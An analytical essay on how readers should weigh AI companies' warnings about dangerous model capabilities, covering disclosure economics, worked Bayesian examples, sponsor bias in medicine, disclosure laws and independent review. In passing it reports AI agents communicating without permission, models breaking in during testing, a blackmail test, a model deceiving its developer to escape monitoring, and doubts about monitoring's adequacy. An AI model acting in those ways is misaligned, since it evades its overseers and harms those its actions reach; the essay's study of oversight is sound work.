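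The result holds only if disclosure costs nothing, readers can detect withholding, and the company can't lie. Milgrom suggested that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law might prevent lies, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes the result depend on strong laws against fraud.

AI companies often don't meet these conditions. Disclosure can help attackers, so a company may stay silent only because it is careful. Readers often don't know which tests a company ran, so they can't tell whether it withheld any. They also can't repeat a published test on an unreleased model. The meaning of "the worst" is also unclear, since an ability that alarms a regulator may please an investor.

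Partial remedies exist, such as METR's table of the evidence it could not discuss and the securities laws that govern a prospectus.

### Acts that cost more if the claim is false

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how an employer could learn about a worker's ability from a degree even if the education taught the worker nothing useful. If studying is easier for able workers, the higher salary a degree brings can be worth the effort for them but not for other workers, so only the able workers get degrees. A costly signal works because of this difference, and an act that is equally hard for everyone need not reveal anything.

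Suppose that holding back a model for three months would cost a company $1 billion in sales but bring publicity worth $600 million. If the model is dangerous, waiting also avoids $1 billion in expected lawsuits and other losses. The company therefore gains $600 million by waiting if the model is dangerous and loses $400 million if it is harmless, so waiting is good evidence of danger.

The signal fails if the publicity is worth $1.2 billion, because the company with the harmless model then gains $200 million by waiting. It also fails if the company lacks the computing power to serve many customers and would lose only $500 million in sales. Outsiders rarely know these amounts, so they could not tell how much Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview.

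A sacrifice also shows only what the person making it believes. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria were probably worried, but their decision doesn't show that their worry was correct.

### A worked example

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more often the company would give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, so the figures here are invented.

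Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so a reader starts with a 20% estimate that any one of them is. A company that gains from alarm issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the others, which makes 180 correct warnings and 480 false ones. Since only 180 of the 660 warnings are correct, a warning raises the reader's estimate to about 27%.

A disinterested source also warns about 90% of the dangerous models, but about only 10% of the others. It gives 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so its warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous to about 69%. The company's warning is weaker evidence only because the company warns about far more of the models that aren't dangerous.

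Suppose an independent laboratory then tests the 660 models that the company warned about. The test is positive for 80% of the dangerous models (144) and 10% of the others (48). A positive result therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 27% to 75%.

| Evidence | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company warns | 90% | 60% | 20% | 27% |
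| Company does not warn | 10% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| Disinterested source warns | 90% | 10% | 20% | 69% |
| Independent test is positive, after the company's warning | 80% | 10% | 27% | 75% |
| Dependent tester reports a positive result, after the company's warning | 90% | 40% | 27% | 46% |
| At least one of three independent tests is positive, after the company's warning | 99% | 27% | 27% | 58% |

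The fifth row describes a tester who depends on the company for access and resolves doubtful cases in the company's favor. If this raises the rate of positive results to 90% for dangerous models and 40% for the others, a positive result increases belief that a model is dangerous to only 46%.

The last row shows that the company can weaken the evidence even if every tester is honest. If it commissions three separate tests and publishes only a positive result, it will have one to publish for 27% of the harmless models. Readers who think it ran a single test will put the probability that the model is dangerous at 75%, when they should put it at 58%.

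When the company wants reassurance instead, a tester's dependence on it can make a clean result much weaker evidence without weakening a report of danger. Suppose a tester who fears losing access reports danger in only 40% of the dangerous models and 5% of the others. Its report of danger is as strong as the independent laboratory's, because each is eight times as likely when the danger is real. But if the initial probability of danger is 20%, a clean result from the independent laboratory lowers it to about 5%, while one from the dependent tester lowers it only to about 14%.

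Readers need to know what a company hoped to hear before they can decide how much to discount the findings of a tester that depends on it. METR admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies had affected how it wrote about OpenAI's agents. If that pressure mainly softened its criticism, its unfavorable findings deserve more confidence than its favorable ones.

### The case against a corporate plot

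In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considered the charges that the companies issued their warnings to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulation, and called all three "clearly false". Alexander is not a neutral judge of AI risk, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast about it, but readers can check most of the evidence he gives.

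His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They and Yann LeCun, who isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

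Others gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions too, by leaving Anthropic. The amount is uncertain. Bode (2026) wrote in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had worked there for only four months, and employees usually earn their shares over several years.

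Alexander also argues that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

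This is unusually good evidence about motive because it includes old records and testimony from someone who was there. Amodei's 2026 proposal to slow AI development closely resembles what Hedley proposed nine years earlier, so Amodei is unlikely to have invented it for the stock listing. The evidence provides much less information about OpenAI, whose president, by Hedley's account, was thinking mainly about money.

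Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The government's order of June 2026 lends this some support, but companies do make foolish plans, and some warnings do little harm to the company that issues them. For example, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay.

### What the argument leaves open

Some critics had already accepted that the warnings were sincere. Karpf wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (September 2026) that AI company insiders really believed their technology might end humanity, but that this was no reason for anyone else to believe it. He thought nearly everyone in AI safety belonged to the Rationalist community, a movement with strong views about AI. If he is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people, because many of them may have reached their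 view by reading the same essays.

In the worked example, each company warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not. If two such companies decide independently, warnings from both raise belief in the danger from 20% to 36%. If the second company only copies the first, belief rises to 27%, the same as after one warning. Karpf's objection is much weaker against the 2024 survey, whose respondents came from the whole field of AI research. However, a list of worried people cannot establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are just as concerned, which requires comparing the rates of concern among insiders and outsiders.

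Sincerity also adds less to a warning's value as evidence than it seems to. If Alexander persuades a reader that a company would give false warnings about only 30% of harmless models instead of 60%, its warning raises the reader's belief that a model is dangerous to 43% instead of 27%. But a sincere person can also give many false warnings. Someone who has worried about AI since 2013 may be inclined to see danger in any powerful new model. Amodei's long record makes his sincerity more plausible, but it also makes it harder to tell how much his latest warning rests on new evidence.

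A further objection concerns what the companies do. In a later post, Alexander opposed the idea that worried employees should quit and alert the world. He wanted to keep open another plan, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as an openly nationalist plan to win the race.

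If so, a company that sincerely fears AI and one that only pretends to fear it may both build it as fast as they can. Their speed leaves readers without the costly signal that would distinguish them, but it doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere.

Critics can also make the charge of regulatory capture without claiming that the companies planned it. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both arguments concern the effect of the companies' influence, so Amodei's views in 2013 don't rebut them.

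Alexander's evidence about motive also doesn't settle whether the warnings draw attention from other problems. Bode calls press coverage of an AI apocalypse a misdirection that hides the failure of American regulators, which could be true even if every warning were honest.

People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reported that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to want AI left unregulated were promoting the claim that AI safety was a "psyop". He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also spreading warnings about AI. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because he owns shares in Anthropic should also discount LeCun's reassurance.

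### General warnings and claims about one model

Alexander's case is about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. The companies have some private evidence on that question, but academics can study much of the same research, and a reader who distrusts Amodei can turn to Bengio instead. However, no test available today can settle the question.

A claim that a particular model can break into banks is different, because the 1,580 researchers had not seen Mythos Preview and their opinions could not confirm what it could do. The company has much more access than outsiders, but its claim is specific enough for them to test eventually, as they did with the claims about Mythos Preview and St. Jude's heart devices.

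Knowing that a company stands to gain from a warning is most useful before there is evidence to check. Once software makers have examined and patched a flaw, the finder's motives hardly matter. A general warning may never be checked in this way, so the record and incentives of the person who gives it remain important.

Readers who confuse the two kinds of claim may wrongly treat proof that a model can hack as proof that its successors will destroy humanity, or wrongly leave a browser unpatched because they doubt that AI will cause extinction.

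### What medicine has learned about sponsors

Medical researchers have better data on how a sponsor's interests affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' studies would.

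The sponsored studies did no worse on standard measures of quality, and they did better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). A careful reader might therefore have found nothing wrong with any one of them. A sponsor can still influence the results by, for example, comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving some trials unpublished.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with records of 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them seem positive, and three were published as the agency had judged them. As a result,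 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the agency had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

Milgrom's skeptical buyer would have assumed the worst about the missing trials, but doctors did not know which trials were missing. The regulator's records showed which ones were. For most dangerous-capability tests, outsiders have no comparable record of what a company ran.

Readers discount sponsored research, though not very precisely. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and source of funding. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors discounted rigorous company trials as well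 as weak ones.

A drug company almost always wants its product to look safe and effective, so readers know which way to correct for its bias. This is harder to tell with an AI company, which may want its model to look dangerous to a customer buying security tools and safe to an official deciding whether to allow its release.

### Whether danger claims persuade people

A warning can help sell a product. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), Steinhart, Carmon and Trope showed smokers a cigarette advertisement with or without a health warning. Smokers who saw the warning ordered fewer cigarettes than those who didn't when delivery was the next day, but more when it was three months later. The researchers argued that the warning made the advertisement seem more trustworthy, and that the danger felt less important when delivery was months away.

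This makes the advertising theory more plausible. But the warning was about harm to the buyer, not how well the product worked, whereas a model's hacking ability is part of its performance. A bank buying software also has lawyers and security staff to examine the purchase, unlike a smoker answering an advertisement.

Most of the evidence on how the public responds to AI warnings concerns worry, as in Hoes and Gilardi's study of stories about existential risk. Greater worry is a reason to expect somewhat more support for regulation, but people can worry more about AI without changing their minds about a particular law or trusting the company that warned them.

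Researchers could test this directly by showing similar groups of people the same finding about the same model, attributed at random to its developer, a rival or a government laboratory. They could then ask participants whether they believed the finding, wanted to use the model or supported a specific rule. Adding a version that described the model's capability without any warning would separate the effect of the danger from the effect of learning that the model is capable.

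## Rules and practices for publishing such findings

Researchers could count the unpublished antidepressant trials only because drug companies had registered their trials with a regulator. AI laws have begun to create similar records but leave most decisions about testing to developers. Much therefore depends on voluntary practices, each of which has drawbacks.

### What the law already requires

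California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of these risks and describes the role of any outside evaluators.

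The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. As worded, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, but a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count. A developer might therefore not have to report a break-in like those of summer 2026, which physically hurt nobody.

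| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The public, except for incident reports, which the state summarizes anonymously |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers | Safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the framework and the state receives the incident reports |
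| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Safety framework, a report on each of the most advanced models, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office, with published summaries where necessary |
| US securities law | Mainly companies with publicly traded shares | Disclosure of facts important to investors | The public |
| US advertising law | Anyone who advertises | Reasonable evidence for factual claims | The regulator, if it investigates |

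The EU code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They also give regulators a fuller account than they give the public. The American biosecurity board wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2011 but had no secure system for sharing the details.

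Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 made it subject to reporting rules that most private companies don't face. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain that a fact is material, and may need to be disclosed, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Since 2023, listed companies have had four business days to report a material cybersecurity incident, and Strauss and colleagues want a similar rule for AI incidents. They also examined more than 7,800 company filings about AI and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive, so formal filings can still be one-sided.

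Securities law also protects investors, not the public. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, patients could die without much effect on the developer's profits.

Advertising law requires a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. A company that tells banks its model finds flaws other tools miss is making such a claim, even if it presents it as a warning. If the company asks Congress for a new law in an essay, that is political speech, which the Constitution protects much more strongly than advertising. An announcement that both promotes a model and calls for a law is hard to classify.

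### When a company has to publish

Requiring developers to publish their findings weakens the charge that they do so to advertise. If a developer must report its risk assessment for every new frontier model, an alarming report is little evidence of its motives, just as people don't read the side effects listed in a drug advertisement as a boast. The requirement also makes a missing report a sign that something went wrong.

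Voluntary promises did not ensure that AI companies published safety reports on time, or at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how companies promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, and in the meantime outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model at all. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

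However, the duty covers only the required report. SB 53 does not require a company to brief journalists, publish an essay by its chief executive or open with the most frightening result. Readers can compare the required report with the company's publicity to see which findings it chose to promote. Companies also cannot use this defense for findings published before SB 53 took effect, such as Anthropic's blackmail test, which came out seven months earlier.

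### What the federal bills would add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

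The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The original July version would have required model cards, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations.

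The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

These bills would do most to change who can check a finding. A developer can now end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome result, but it could not dismiss a government inspector. But officials have their own interests, and the order against Fable 5 showed that they can act on evidence the public cannot see. The White House is also pressing leading developers to hire external safety auditors by its deadline of December 31.

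### Fixing tests and thresholds in advance

A company that decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the results can reach whatever conclusion it prefers. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained that developers published scores without explaining why they showed that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its threshold for dangerous ability, and did not say what result would have led to a different conclusion.

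In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they got the best performance out of the model, and how well people did on the same task. They also state what results would have overturned their conclusion. A company could write that statement before testing and publish a hash of it to prove that it did so.

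A standard like this makes weak tests easier to spot but does not strengthen them. Tests also become outdated. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic had said one biology test was too easy to rule out danger in Claude Sonnet 3.7, then reported results for the Claude 4 models without repeating that warning.

Companies revise their thresholds too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may correct a bad definition or avoid an inconvenient one. Readers could judge which if the company reported its results under both the old and new thresholds.

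The best argument against relying on fixed tests is that the most important danger may be one nobody planned to look for. OpenAI was testing hacking ability when about 1,200 of its agents began communicating without permission. Medical researchers label unexpected results "exploratory" to tell readers that the study was not designed to test for them. AI companies could do the same without delaying an urgent warning.

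### Reporting failures and false alarms

A success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts the model had. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A company could accurately report either figure. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

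For a model that looks for software flaws, readers also need the number of false alarms, including those the company filtered out before counting. Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview left those out.

Companies should also report their own mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that for eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors. These conversations numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most news coverage led with a different part of the report. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but a serious failure described deep in a long document may get less attention than it should.

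Anthropic also admitted that its first search for break-ins during testing had missed one from January 2026, which it found while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The admission makes the later, larger search more credible, and the discovery shows that preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the review begins.

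A high failure rate can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model breaks into a system in only 1% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50. The model fails 99% of the time, but an attacker would succeed after spending about $5,000 on average. Companies should therefore report the cost of a success as well as the failure rate.

### Outside review before publication

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"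 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR accepted Anthropic's rating but rejected much of the argument for it. Readers of the public report could have questioned that argument, but they had no way to know about the examples Anthropic had withheld.

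The review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The right to block publication still matters, because the public might never learn of a blocked review.

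The review also came 67 days after the report, when most journalists had moved on. An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), avoided this delay because the evaluators worked from drafts. Both organizations revised their documents along the way. Reviewing drafts lets a company correct a claim before publishing it, but can also hide how much was wrong with the first draft.

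METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic planned changes in response. In May 2026, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original so readers could see what the evaluators had thought before the changes.

Anthropic has since given METR better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised a METR team access much like an employee's and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require redactions. Under the newer terms, METR may reveal when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In November,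 METR disclosed under these terms that it could not publish most of its best evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects to METR's free use of the companies' models, and traces some of its funding to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Most importantly, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

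These facts show that METR lacks the independence an auditor or bank regulator should have, but not that it has softened its conclusions. Gyges was also writing a month before METR published its harsh criticism of the August report. Given that lack of independence, METR's criticism of Anthropic is stronger evidence than its agreement that the risk was low.

Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2 and now policy chief at Hugging Face. Review takes time, so it suits a system card better than a notice of an attack in progress. Hugging Face was right to publish its first notice within days.

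### Telling defenders and governments first

A developer whose model finds software flaws can follow the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, with a deadline such as the traditional 90 days. If the danger is the model itself, there is no patch to wait for, but early notice can still help hospitals, banks or biosecurity agencies prepare.

If a company decides who hears about a finding first, it may choose its best customers or the organizations it hopes to win over. Project Glasswing gave early access to many important defenders, but also to large companies that might later pay for the model. A neutral coordinator could instead choose recipients by how exposed they are. CERT/CC has long played a similar role for software flaws.

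A bank that gets early notice of a serious flaw in a supplier's product could also sell the supplier's shares before the public finds out, as Muddy Waters did openly with St. Jude. Early recipients should therefore promise not to trade on the information.

An intelligence agency might prefer to keep a flaw secret for its own use, and the order against Fable 5 gave companies reason to fear that warning the government early will cost them sales. Setting a publication date in advance would limit officials' ability to suppress a finding but would not stop them from restricting the model. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should also hear of new abilities soon after companies notice them.

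### Separating findings from products and policy requests

Readers can judge a finding more easily if its publisher doesn't use the announcement to advertise a product or ask for a law. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's first admission about Hugging Face both promoted products.

Publishing these findings cannot be completely separated from advertising and lobbying. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, so the company will usually publish its findings on the day it is promoting the product. Defenders may also need to know about a tool that can find or repair security flaws, and a finding may be a good reason to change the law.

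Separation can even mislead readers, because an announcement that never mentions that the company sells security software may look more neutral than it is. A reasonable compromise is to put the evidence in one document and the product and policy proposals in others, with links between them. Journalists could then quote the evidence without repeating the sales pitch, though the company would still benefit from publishing them all on the same day.

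### Declaring interests

A company could state what it sells, which laws it wants and how it would benefit if readers believed the finding. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment suggesting that such disclosures can backfire.

The researchers asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a value to each volunteer. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some of the volunteers whose advisers earned more from high estimates about this conflict of interest.

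Advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less money. The researchers suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate because the volunteers had been warned, and that they raised their figures to make up for the expected discount.

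An AI company could react in the same way, feeling free to write a bolder headline because it has declared its interests. But the volunteers could not count the coins themselves, and a declaration is less likely to do harm when readers can check the evidence. Readers may also become too distrustful, like the doctors who distrusted rigorous company trials as well as weak ones.

A declaration of legislative interests needs to be more specific than one of financial interests. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was stronger than that act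 in some ways and weaker in others, but objected to how much state law it would have replaced.

Anthropic could truthfully have said that it supported federal regulation, and readers would have learned none of this. A useful declaration would name the bills a company supports or opposes, link to any drafts it has given lawmakers, and list its payments to political groups. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill better, and defended its record by listing decisions he said had cost it money, including its support for SB 53 and the delayed release of Mythos Preview.

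### Holding reassuring results to the same standard

When a company publishes detailed evidence of danger but only a sentence about safety, readers can check its warnings more easily than its reassurances. Reassuring test results can be very wrong. In Stein-Perlman's example, Meta reported that one of its models did poorly on hacking tests, but when other researchers gave the model better tools and instructions, its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that it was safe.

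Applying the same standard to alarming and reassuring results may not be enough. One successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave up too early. If a model succeeds in 3% of attempts, testers who try ten times will see only failures 74% of the time. They would need about 100 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. A reassuring report should therefore state how many times the testers tried, what tools the model had and how low a success rate the test could detect.

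Publishing reassuring results in detail could show attackers which models the developer guards least, and small developers may not be able to afford hundreds of expert tests. A company could also hide the important results among dozens of reassuring ones. Publishing a short summary and giving an outside evaluator the full records would reduce these problems, but the public would again have to depend on the evaluator.

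METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Reviewing several companies together makes it harder for one of them to look safe just because it tested less.

### One announcement written two ways

Suppose the company in the invented banking example ran its new model 2,000 times on 40 banking programs for $60,000. The model reported 500 possible flaws. Outside reviewers checked a random sample of 100 and found 70 real flaws, 20 of them serious. That suggests about 100 serious flaws among the 500 reports, give or take about 35. An older model that anyone can buy found about 60 serious flaws for the same money. The new model also wrote working attacks for 3 of the 20 confirmed serious flaws, on test systems with no defenders.

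The company could announce these results in either of two ways.

| Item | Promotional version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Our new model finds hidden flaws in the software that runs the world's banks | Our new model found an estimated 100 serious flaws in 40 banking programs |
| Flaws | "Hundreds of flaws" | 500 reports, of which reviewers checked 100 and found 70 real and 20 serious |
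| Attacks | "It can turn flaws into working attacks" | It did so for 3 of 20 serious flaws, on test systems with no defenders |
| Effort | Not mentioned | 2,000 runs for $60,000, or about $600 per serious flaw |
| Comparison | "Our most capable model yet" | An older public model found about 60 serious flaws for the same money |
| Threshold | "We have decided not to release it" | In January we said we would hold back a model that wrote two such attacks, and this one wrote three |
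| Outside check | "Security experts confirmed serious flaws" | The reviewers' names, who paid them, and where they disagreed with us |
| Defenders | "Banks should act now" | The affected products, the date we told each maker, and the date we will publish the details |
| Product | A link to buy our security tool | A separate page about the tool |
| Policy | "Congress must act" | A separate statement naming the bill we support and the rivals it would burden |
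| Interests | Not mentioned | We sell security software to banks and expect this finding to increase demand |

The promotional version misleads mainly by omission. Every factual statement in it is true, so a regulator might struggle to object to it. "Hundreds of flaws" is accurate, since about 350 of the reports are probably real, but it leaves out that most of those flaws aren't serious. A reader would also assume that older models couldn't have found them.

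The better version still requires some trust, because the company chose the programs, the reviewers and the threshold, and outsiders can't rerun the test while the model is private. But they can check the flaws once the details are published, and the bank's head of security can already ask her suppliers about the affected products.

The comparison with the older model is the most useful line for her, and the one the company has the least reason to publish. Attackers can already use the older model to find more than half as many serious flaws as the new one, so keeping the new model private will not be enough to protect her bank.
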